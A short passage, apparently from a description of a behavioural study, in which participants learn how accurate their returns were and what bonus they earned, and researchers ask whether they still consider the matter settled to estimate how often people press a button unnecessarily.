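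The participants would learn at the end how accurate their returns were and what bonus they had earned. The researchers could then ask whether they still considered the matter settled. The share who changed their minds would be a rough estimate of how often people press the button when the repair doesn't warrant it.
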